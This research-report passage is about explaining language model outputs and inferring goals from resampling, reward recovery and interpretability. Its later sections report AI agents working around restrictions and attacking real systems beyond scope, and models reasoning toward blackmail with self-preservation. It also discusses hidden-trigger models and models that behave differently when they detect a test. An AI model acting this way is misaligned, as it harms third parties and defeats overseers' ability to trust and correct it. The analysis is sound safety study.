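
The table gives the share of texts with at least one sudden shift and the estimated chance of sampling a whole reply without choosing a token that greatly changes the outcome distribution. Most tasks had about 30 questions.

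| Task | Texts with a sudden shift | Average chance of avoiding a large change |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| Maths problems, multiple choice | 30% | 33% |
| Maths problems, open answer | 27% | 18% |
| Exam questions | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA | 32% | 26% |
| Stories with two possible endings | 7% | 27% |

In the coin-flip results, none of the greedy replies had a sudden shift, yet the chance of avoiding a large change was only 20%. The two columns differ because greedy decoding can leave the outcome distribution almost unchanged at every step, while sampling occasionally takes an unlikely token that leads to another answer. These small risks add up, and an explanation of the greedy text would not reveal them. If a reply has 30 points where a token with probability 5% would change the answer, the chance of sampling none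 of those tokens is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%.

With 30 continuations, the estimates are noisy. If the true probability of an answer is 0.5, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the curve rises and falls even when the true probability stays the same. Analysing one reply also took about a million tokens. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) address both problems with two open models of 8 billion parameters. They collected 200 continuations at each point for 100 multiple-choice exam questions, and 1,000 for two questions. They resampled an ordinary chat model at every token and a reasoning model at every sentence, which took 1.77 billion tokens in total.

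With this many samples, the curves became smooth almost everywhere, and only the sharp shifts remained. The noise fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of continuations, as expected for independent draws from a fixed distribution. Most of the small movements in low-sample curves are therefore sampling error and don't show that the model is sensitive to every word.

Neighbouring points have nearly the same outcome distribution, so they can share samples. *Forking Fast* first locates the sudden shifts in the distribution, then averages over nearby points without crossing a shift. Within the stable stretches, this gives the same accuracy with about a fifteenth of the sampling. If the method must also locate the shifts as accurately as before, it needs about a quarter of the sampling. The second figure is the relevant one for finding which token decided the answer.

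Smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw counts for the largest shifts, where the outcome distribution moved by at least 0.20 between neighbouring points. Resampling at fewer points saves money but can miss a shift. Near shifts, the error in total variation distance was 0.067 when the researchers resampled at every fourth token and 0.159 at every sixteenth. The continuations were short, at most 400 tokens for the chat model and 1,536 for the reasoning model. The exam questions have four possible answers and are easy to label, unlike a decision such as whether to blackmail someone, which other researchers have studied by resampling.

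### Where the experiments meet the theory

No fast algorithm can guarantee a reason close to the smallest possible size in the worst case, but the reasons Vafa and colleagues found with a simple search were, on average, within a factor of 1.2 of the smallest. They measured this on 40 prompts that were short enough for an exhaustive search to finish. Nobody knows the minimum for longer prompts, so Chang and colleagues could show that their search beat other methods but not how close it came to the smallest reason.

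The measurements of sampling noise match the calculations in the previous section, where the number of samples needed at one point didn't depend on the length of the text. A longer text needs more samples in total because it has more points to check. Checking every token of a 500-token reply, with two likely alternatives at each and 200 continuations for each alternative, takes 200,000 continuations. The smoothing in *Forking Fast* reduces this number because most tokens hardly affect the answer, which the complexity results don't assume.

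None of the experiments tests the prediction that explaining a text can be harder than explaining a token, and explaining an answer harder still. A test would need to measure how the work grows with prompt length for each target. The experiments also define an explanation differently. Vafa and colleagues keep words, Chang and colleagues remove them, and Nguyen and MExGen assign scores. Forking Paths does not change the prompt. It identifies "Mia" as the point where GPT-3.5 went wrong, but not which words in the question made "Mia" likely. None of the experiments searches for the kind of explanation that definitions (d) and (e) describe, a small set of prompt words that preserves an outcome distribution when the rest of the prompt changes.

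A more direct test would use one model, one set of prompt templates and one replacement distribution. Researchers would find the smallest sufficient reason for the first token, for the greedy text and for the distribution of final answers, then repeat the search with longer templates. The results would show how the size of the reasons and the number of model runs grow in ordinary cases, which the worst-case theorems do not establish.

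## What each target can reveal about goals in theory

People who ask why a model refused a request or broke a rule often want to know whether the model has a goal and, if so, what it is. The word "goal" has three meanings that are easy to confuse. A goal can be a reward, meaning a score that the behaviour maximises within its constraints. It can be an internal representation, meaning a state of the network that stands for an outcome and steers what the model writes. Or it can be a disposition to bring about the same outcome in many situations, including unfamiliar ones.

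One of these can be present without the others. For example, a chess program might look up its moves in a table of won games. As long as the opponent follows those games, the program plays as if it maximised its chance of winning. But it contains no representation of winning, and it has no disposition to win, because it has no move to look up once the opponent departs from those games.

### From probabilities to a reward

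The reward is the easiest of the three to connect with a model's probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring rule or a second model gives each reply a number $r(x, y)$, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers often also penalise the model for departing from a reference model, usually the same model before this training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the aim as choosing $p$ to maximise

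$$E_{y \sim p}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A little algebra turns this into $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$, where

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the best possible model is $p^*$. It multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with the reply's reward. Solving for the reward gives

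$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

One full sequence therefore determines its reward only up to an unknown constant, $\beta \ln Z(x)$. Two replies to the same prompt share that constant, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Suppose β = 0.1, and training made one reply 20 times as probable as before and another half as probable. The first reply's reward is the constant plus 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.30. The second's is the constant minus about 0.07, so the difference is about 0.37.

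Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two replies' rewards determines how often people prefer one to the other. If the difference is 0.37, people prefer the reply with the higher reward 59% of the time. Because β is small, this mild preference can produce a fortyfold change in the replies' relative probability.

The whole output distribution gives every such difference for the prompt, but not the constant. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same optimal model if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, a reward of 1 for every reply to one prompt and 0 for every reply to another leaves the reference model unchanged on both, so we can't tell from the model's probabilities that replies to the first prompt earned more reward.

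### What grouping hides

An outcome distribution gives less information about the reward, because one label can cover replies with different rewards. For an event $A$, such as all refusals, the formula above becomes

$$\beta \ln \frac{p^*(A \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} = \beta \ln E_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x, y)/\beta} \mid y \in A\big] - \beta \ln Z(x).$$

This version is derived in this report. The first term on its right-hand side is a soft average of the rewards in the group, which gives the most weight to the highest ones. Very different sets of rewards can have the same soft average. In the table, β is 0.1, and a reply's reward is 0 unless the column heading gives another value.

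| Replies to the lyrics request | Reference model | Trained model if every refusal earns 0.22 | Trained model if only apologetic refusals earn 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals with an apology | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Refusals without an apology | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Replies with the lyrics | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both rewards raise the refusal rate from 50% to 90%, but the output distribution distinguishes them. Someone who knew only the refusal rates would probably conclude that training rewarded refusing, even in the last column, where it rewarded apologising while refusing.

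### What one token's ratio means

A single token usually has no reward of its own. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the whole reward arrives with the end token. What an earlier token changes is the reward still to come. Define the value of an unfinished text as the soft average of the rewards of its possible completions:

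$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \ln E_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x, y)/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t}\big].$$

For a complete text, this is simply its reward. The ratio for one token then satisfies

$$\beta \ln \frac{p^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t}).$$

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general formula that also allows rewards in the middle of a text. It identifies the right-hand side as an advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning that measures how much a choice improves on the value of the position before it. That value averages over all the alternatives at that step.

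Suppose the reference model starts its answer to a maths question with "Let" or "The", each half the time. "Let" begins a worked solution, which is right 80% of the time, and "The" begins a bare answer, which is right 20% of the time. The reward is 0.22 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1.

| Step | Reference probability | Trained probability | Ratio | β × log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
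| "Let" | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.48 | 0.039 |
| Right answer after "Let" | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.22 | 0.020 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.52 | −0.065 |
| Right answer after "The" | 0.20 | 0.69 | 3.46 | 0.124 |

The two right answers earn the same reward, and the last column adds up to 0.059 for both texts, but the values for individual tokens differ considerably. The right answer has a much larger ratio after "The" because the reference model was unlikely to reach it from there. "Let" became more probable although the reward doesn't depend on that word.

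Token ratios also cannot show when the reward arrived. A training scheme that gave a reward of 0.039 for writing "Let" and 0.020 for the right answer after it, with matching rewards for the other tokens, would produce the same model. Such a scheme adds the change in some function of the text so far to each token's reward, which is called potential shaping. Rafailov and colleagues use potential shaping to define which token rewards are equivalent.

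Token ratios can still help locate what matters in a text. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the offer from 38 thousand to 250 thousand and the job from entry level to management. The token scores of a trained 2.8-billion-parameter model stood out at both errors and changed little elsewhere. This is a selected example, and the scores still measure advantages.

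### Where the argument can fail

Rafailov and colleagues also point out that any language model is optimal for some token reward. Subtracting the reference model's log probabilities from the trained model's and multiplying by β gives a reward that the trained model maximises. Such a reward exists even if a software bug scrambled the training, so its existence is no evidence that the model has a goal in any interesting sense. The recovered reward is informative about the training reward only if training came close to its optimum.

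Real training stops before the log ratios reach their final size. If each had reached only half that size, the two replies in the earlier example would appear to differ by 0.18 instead of 0.37, so their order would be right but the difference would be too small. The error is less regular for replies that the model never wrote during training. These replies were never scored, so their probabilities changed only as a side effect of what the model learned from others. The implied reward for a one-in-a-billion text therefore mostly reflects how training generalised.

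The reference model may also be unavailable, and the trained model's probabilities are a poor substitute. Suppose the reply that became 20 times as probable started at 1 in 100,000, and the reply that became half as probable started at 1 in 100. The trained model writes the second reply 25 times as often as the first, although the first has the higher reward. A model can give a text high probability simply because people often write similar text. Even when the reference model is available, the ratio reflects only the training that came after it. If the reference model had already learned to refuse, the ratio would not reflect the reward that taught it to refuse.

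*IR³* (2026) estimates a reward from samples instead. It trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's reply from among replies by the baseline model. This method needs the baseline model but no token probabilities. However, according to the paper, several rewards can produce the same behaviour.

Even if training is perfect and every probability is known, the formula gives the training reward, apart from the constants, which is a goal only in the sense that the behaviour maximises it. In the maths example, the model might represent the correctness of its answer, the approval of whoever marks it, or neither, and the probabilities would be the same as long as the marker is always right.

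### What behaviour leaves open

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes its central difficulty, which is that many different rewards make any given behaviour optimal. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell proposed a heuristic for picking one reward, which is to choose the one that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

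In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which rewards remain possible given unlimited data of several kinds. What the data reveals depends largely on whether the agent always takes a best action or only takes better actions more often. If it always takes a best action, its behaviour reveals which actions are best but not by how much. Greedy decoding loses information in a similar way. In the maths example, the greedy text is the same for any positive reward, whether 0.22 or 22: "Let" and the right answer. With sampled text, the probabilities also reveal the size of the difference.

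Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited samples do not constrain the reward in states the agent cannot reach. If a language model is tested on a fixed set of prompts, the samples therefore do not constrain the reward for replies to any other prompt.

The problem gets worse for agents that act in the world, because their environment is partly random. Suppose an agent calls a tool that works half the time in testing. One reward gives 1 whether the call works or not, and another gives 11 for success and −9 for failure. Both average 1, so both lead to the same behaviour in the test. If the tool works 60% of the time after release, a call is worth 1 under the first reward and 3 under the second. If it works 40% of the time, a call is worth −1 under the second reward, and the agent has a reason to avoid it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the expected reward can take any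 value wherever the new environment differs from the old one, if rewards depend on what happens after an action.

Observing the agent in several environments can partly solve this problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if an agent takes better actions more often, in the way the formulas above assume, observers can recover its reward up to a constant by seeing it in sufficiently different environments. In the example, someone could change how often the tool works and watch whether the agent calls it more. This is a good theoretical argument for testing a model in many situations, but it assumes that the same reward explains the behaviour in all of them, which is part of what someone looking for a disposition wants to find out.

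All of these results also assume a known link between reward and behaviour. As AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains, the standard algorithms treat the agent as optimal apart from some noise, which is usually wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption. They describe an agent as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. A model that refuses to give out lyrics could be

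- a competent planner with a reward for refusing,
- a planner that always does the worst possible thing, with a reward for supplying the lyrics, or
- a planner that ignores its reward and refuses anyway.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour does not identify the goal behind it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. A planner that ignores its reward takes little more code than the behaviour itself, so it is among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more instructions, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the sensible one. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. They conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as a reasonable planner, and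 that no amount of behaviour can supply them.

Their paper is about inferring what humans want. A language model's developers know its training reward and algorithm, which rules out many strange combinations as accounts of the training, but not as accounts of the computation that training produced. Evidence from inside the network could help explain that computation. The theorem doesn't cover such evidence because it concerns observers who see only behaviour.

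### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) examines how well a proposed goal predicts an agent's behaviour, rather than which reward the agent maximises. This approach follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Given a utility function, which scores outcomes, the method constructs the most random behaviour that achieves each level of success. It then selects the behaviour that best predicts the agent's actual choices, takes the average log probability it assigns to them, and subtracts the average log probability under uniform guessing.

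In their example, a mouse stands between two places where cheese may appear, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69.

The calculation needs the agent's whole policy, which is the probability that it takes each action in each situation. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese whenever the cheese is on the left, so a single run may look purposeful. Over both cheese positions, the mouse succeeds half the time and scores 0. The same applies to refusals, for example in two hypothetical models that receive harmful and harmless requests equally often.

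| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 90% | 90% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 10% | 90% |
| Score for the goal of refusing only harmful requests | 0.37 | 0 |
| Score for the goal of refusing everything | 0 | 0.37 |

For a harmful request, the two models have the same outcome distribution and could even have the same output distribution. They differ in how these distributions change from one prompt to another. Explaining the output for a single prompt, at any level of detail, doesn't show that difference.

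MacDermott and colleagues list several limits of their score. It depends on which outcomes the analyst considers. If the outcomes are the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for some utility function, so they advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. Model B's score for refusing everything has this weakness. A later outcome, such as whether the user obtains dangerous instructions, would be a better choice. The score also covers only the situations in which the agent was observed, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places. Finally, the score doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19.

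An agent can behave optimally for a known reward and still appear to have a different goal. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had an agent cross a grid of 40 squares to reach a target area next to a cliff, and enlarged the target from one square to several. The agent's goal-directedness score for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score stayed high when the method searched for the utility function that best fit the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its path better than the true reward did.

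The measure also does not reliably distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the outcome. If a model can please a user only by giving correct answers, the score can't show that pleasing the user was its goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score measures an objective property of the agent. Their strongest point is that the same behavior can fit several goals, described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Each added detail creates another candidate goal, so the answer depends on which candidates the analyst starts with. They add that the method models one agent at a time, while a mouse competing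 with another mouse has to guess what its rival will do.

MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this. They describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and they follow Dennett in tying goals to usefulness in prediction. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that such scores may be useful if researchers state their assumptions. The disagreement matters most when someone uses a high score to make a claim about a representation inside the model, which the score doesn't support.

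Looking for the representation directly also has problems. Rajcic and Søgaard note that different internal mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, and that a goal may depend partly on the environment. For example, a mouse might reliably find cheese by looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because researchers usually examine a model's activations while it works on a task, and those can contain information that is hard to read from the weights.

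*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues for combining behavioural and representational evidence. Behaviour alone can mislead, because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and an agent with a harmful goal may behave well while that is useful to it.

### Identical on every test

Suppose developers test a model on a million prompts. Model C declines the lyrics request nine times in ten. Model D has the same output distribution as model C for every prompt, except that it always supplies the lyrics if the prompt contains a particular ten-digit number. None of the test prompts contains that number.

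The two models match on every explanation target in the tests. They assign the same probability to each token after every prefix and to each full sequence, so the total variation distance between their output distributions is zero. The rewards implied by their probabilities are also the same for those prompts, up to the usual constants. But the models have different dispositions, which no analysis of the million output distributions can reveal.

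Sufficient reasons do little better. A strict sufficient reason must hold for every possible replacement of the rest of the prompt, so the special number could change which sets qualify. Probabilistic reasons depend on the replacement distribution. If that distribution fills a ten-digit field at random, the special number comes up on average once in ten billion draws, and the shares that decide whether a set is a δ-sufficient reason are almost identical for the two models. A sample of ten million redrawn prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of including the number.

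Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies the case where the difference depends on signs of a test. He proves that if a model can respond to such signs, passing a finite set of tests leaves more than one possible account of how it behaves elsewhere. To show that a model can respond this way in practice, he trained a small Llama model that complied fully when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and less reliably when the prompt only implied it. He also notes that a model may depend on these signs because it learned superficial features of tests, or because it serves different objectives in different contexts, and that both would produce the same behavior in the tests. Testing can still find violations, and a wider range of prompts rules out more of the possible accounts.

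Testing every possible prompt would establish a model's disposition, at least in situations that prompts can describe, but not its representation. For example, the request filter from the first section has eight possible inputs. One program could check for an account, a confirmed age and a restricted term, while another could look up the result in a table of the eight answers. Both programs give the same answer for every input and have the same sufficient reasons, but only the first has an internal step that combines the account check with the age check.

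### Why a sufficient reason is not a motive

A sufficient reason identifies the parts of the prompt that keep the output the same, but not the motive, which is what the output is for. Suppose the words "complete lyrics" are a 0.95-sufficient reason for a refusal. The model might refuse because it is disposed to protect copyright, because it represents a reviewer who would object, or because its training data contained many refusals after those words. The sufficient reason would be the same in all three cases.

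The reason might not even reflect the reward. If the reference model already refused whenever those words appeared, and later training gave every reply to such prompts the same reward, the trained model would refuse just as often and for the same sufficient reason. We could discover this by comparing the two models, but not by explaining the trained model's output alone.

Telling motives apart requires prompts for which they predict different outcomes. If the song is out of copyright, a model that protects copyright should supply the lyrics, while a model that reacts to the words should still refuse. If the prompt states that nobody will review the reply, a model that refuses because of a possible reviewer should refuse less often, provided it treats the statement as true. These predictions concern changes in the refusal rate, so the natural target is the outcome distribution, measured over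 many prompts. A consistent pattern would be evidence of a disposition. To find out whether a representation of a reviewer produces this pattern, researchers would need to change that representation inside the network and measure the refusal rate again.

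## Experiments and incidents that bear on a model's goals

Researchers can already change some representations inside a network and observe what the model then writes. A well-known example involves the very small goal of ending a line of verse with a rhyme.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, chose its tokens. In one test, the model was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that the network already represented "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they had guessed that the model wrote such lines word by word without much forethought.

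They then suppressed the representation of "rabbit" at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The word represented at the line break therefore influenced the next line.

Inputs and outputs alone could not have shown this. A model that picks "rabbit" at the line break and one that plans nothing could produce identical next-word probabilities, like the two programs for the request filter in the previous section. An experimenter could replace "grab it" with words that have a different rhyme and check whether the early words of the second line change. A change would show that the rhyme affects more than the last word, but not that the model had already chosen a particular word.

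The LessWrong post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* quotes a smaller example from one of the researchers. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To write "An" instead of "A", it has to anticipate a word that starts with a vowel. If the model always gives this answer to the question, the question is a sufficient reason for "An", but that reason leaves out "astronomer", the word that makes "An" correct.

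The planned rhyme is a goal in the sense that it represents an outcome inside the model and steers what the model writes. It lasts for one line, and the evidence comes from a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. The researchers also knew roughly what to look for because a couplet has to rhyme, but someone looking for a goal that a model never states has no such guide.

### What the record of one run can establish

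Most evidence about misbehaviour outside the laboratory consists of full sequences. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways they should not have. The models submitted sensitive forms, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, exploited a basic software flaw, or got around the limits of their own browsing tool. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company describes most of these cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

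Each record proves that the behaviour was possible for that model in that situation, but not how likely it was. One bad run could come from a model that misbehaves half the time, or from one that misbehaves once in a million runs and was run a million times. Estimating the rate also requires counting the uneventful runs, which a search for bad runs leaves out.

The cause is just as uncertain. One of the form submissions has a simpler possible explanation than "persistence", which sounds like a disposition to finish tasks. The model was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions prohibited several kinds of action but "did not rule out form submissions". The model may have put finishing its task ahead of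 a rule, or it may have followed incomplete instructions without considering who would read the form. Repeating the assignment with an explicit ban on submitting forms would help to distinguish these explanations.

Repeated runs give an estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent draws from the same outcome distribution, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 11% to 35%. The behaviour was therefore not a rare event under the test conditions, which included internet access and disabled safeguards.

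The rate of nine bad runs in 43 doesn't explain the agent's actions, because it could come from a model that knowingly attacks real systems or from one that believes it is in a fictional test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test.

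### Rerunning an incident from the middle

Investigators can learn more by restarting a recorded run partway through and resampling from there, as in the Forking Paths experiments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) applies this method to earlier incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

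In one incident, an internal research model broke into outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. A reader of the transcript might conclude that the model stops when it finds that a target is real. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it recognised the name and let it take up to ten more actions. Anthropic then repeated the test after changing the evidence or writing the start of the model's next piece of reasoning.

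| Change to the record | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The original ending was rare. Evidence that the company was real mattered, since the model never stopped without it, but the model seldom stopped even with it. The neutral statement is a useful control because it shows how much inserting text alone can change the rate.

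Even at a stopping rate of 5.5% per ten actions, the model might soon have stopped anyway. If each stretch of ten actions were independent, the probability that the model would still be going would be 0.57 after 100 actions and 0.06 after 500. But if the stretches are strongly correlated, a model that fails to stop once may never stop. Anthropic doesn't know whether the stretches are closer to independent or strongly correlated.

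In another experiment in the same investigation, new instructions let the research model end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. The model then gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its original target. This counts against the idea that it would pursue the task no matter what. Its persistence depended at least partly on having no approved way to stop.

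The Claude Mythos 5 incident shows why it is risky to treat a model's written reasoning as the cause of its actions. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and in July 2026 Anthropic concluded that it had attacked real targets because it believed this. In the later experiments, researchers restarted the run just before the model committed to a harmful plan and added signs that the systems were real. The share of continuations acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

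So the model's stated belief could change a great deal without changing its actions. Anthropic withdrew its July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements. Certainty affected the model's actions more than doubt did. When the model was told outright in an added line that the system was a live host on the public internet, it never continued with the original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

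Timing also mattered when Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A fixed goal of staying within scope should not fade within three turns, and a fixed goal of finishing the task should not give way so easily to a reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action because the preceding text already follows it.

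A weakness of rerunning from the middle is that the prefix contains the model's earlier harmful actions, so some of the misbehaviour in the reruns may only continue them. Another Claude model also simulated some of the responses from the computer systems, and these may have been unrealistic. Anthropic says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The July mistake is a reason to doubt that ranking, at least when the model's account of itself is in dispute.

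### Resampling a decision to blackmail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses resampling as its main method to study self-preservation, a goal that many people have suspected in language models. In the scenario, taken from earlier work at Anthropic, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that the company will wipe it at five o'clock and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him, and they sometimes mention their own survival in their reasoning. The study tests whether the sentences about survival contribute to the decision.

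The researchers used four open reasoning models: two from the Qwen family, one Llama model modified by Nvidia, and DeepSeek R1. They collected 20 transcripts from each model that led to blackmail. For each sentence of the reasoning, they generated 100 continuations at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. A judge model sorted the final responses into six categories, ranging from explicit blackmail through professional appeals to acceptance. The reasoning sentences also received labels, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or self-preservation.

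The basic importance measure compares two outcome distributions. For one of them, the sentence $S_i$ stays in the text. For the other, the model writes a new sentence in its place and continues from there, and only continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning count. The importance is the KL divergence between them:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(A \mid S_i \text{ replaced}) \,\|\, p(A \mid S_i \text{ kept})\big),$$

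where $A$ is the category of the final response.

By this measure, all sentence types looked about equally important. But a reasoning model often repeats itself. If replacing sentence 10 removes a plan that the model then restates in sentence 14, the replacement has little effect even if the plan is essential. Macar and colleagues therefore kept removing the content and generating a new continuation until the content no longer reappeared. They call the number of removals needed the sentence's resilience.

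Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models. A statement such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" usually disappeared for good after one to four removals. The researchers then recalculated importance using only continuations in which nothing similar to the original sentence reappeared. On this measure, self-preservation sentences scored about 0.001 to 0.003, and planning sentences scored higher.

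Pinsker's inequality, from the section on definitions, converts those small KL divergences into limits on changes in probability. At a divergence of 0.001, the probability of any category or group of categories can change by at most 2.2 percentage points, and at 0.003 the limit is 3.9 points. If the blackmail rate is 50%, an estimate from 100 continuations has a standard error of 5 points, so an effect this small would be too small to detect for a single sentence, and the finding has to rest on averages over many sentences.

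Macar and colleagues also tried to prevent blackmail by adding sentences to the models' reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other transcripts changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. This is partly because models tended to ignore or overrule sentences that didn't fit the surrounding reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, 24 to 28% of the imported sentences had no effect on the text around them, compared with 11% of the model's own.

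In any experiment that edits a transcript, including those on the security incidents, a small effect can mean that the inserted idea is irrelevant to the model's decision, or that the model didn't treat the insertion as its own reasoning. For self-preservation, the effects stayed small even when the model had produced the sentences itself, which makes the second explanation less likely in that case.

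### Influences that the reasoning never mentions

A model can also respond to something without writing about it. Macar and colleagues studied this in a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, using multiple-choice questions. Some prompts hinted at a wrong answer, for example by saying that a professor thinks the answer is B. The researchers ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint. For each question, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

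They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of that reasoning, and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this, keeping one more sentence each time. Changing the prompt while holding a prefix fixed makes single tokens hard to explain, but here they did it deliberately, so that the hint could influence the continuations only through the sentences it had helped to produce.

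The share of continuations ending in the hinted answer generally rose as the prefix grew, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind in such reasoning, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Macar and colleagues call this gradual influence nudged reasoning. They think this describes the results better than the idea that the answer is fixed from the start and the reasoning is an invented justification, partly because such hints leave the response unchanged more than 80% of the time.

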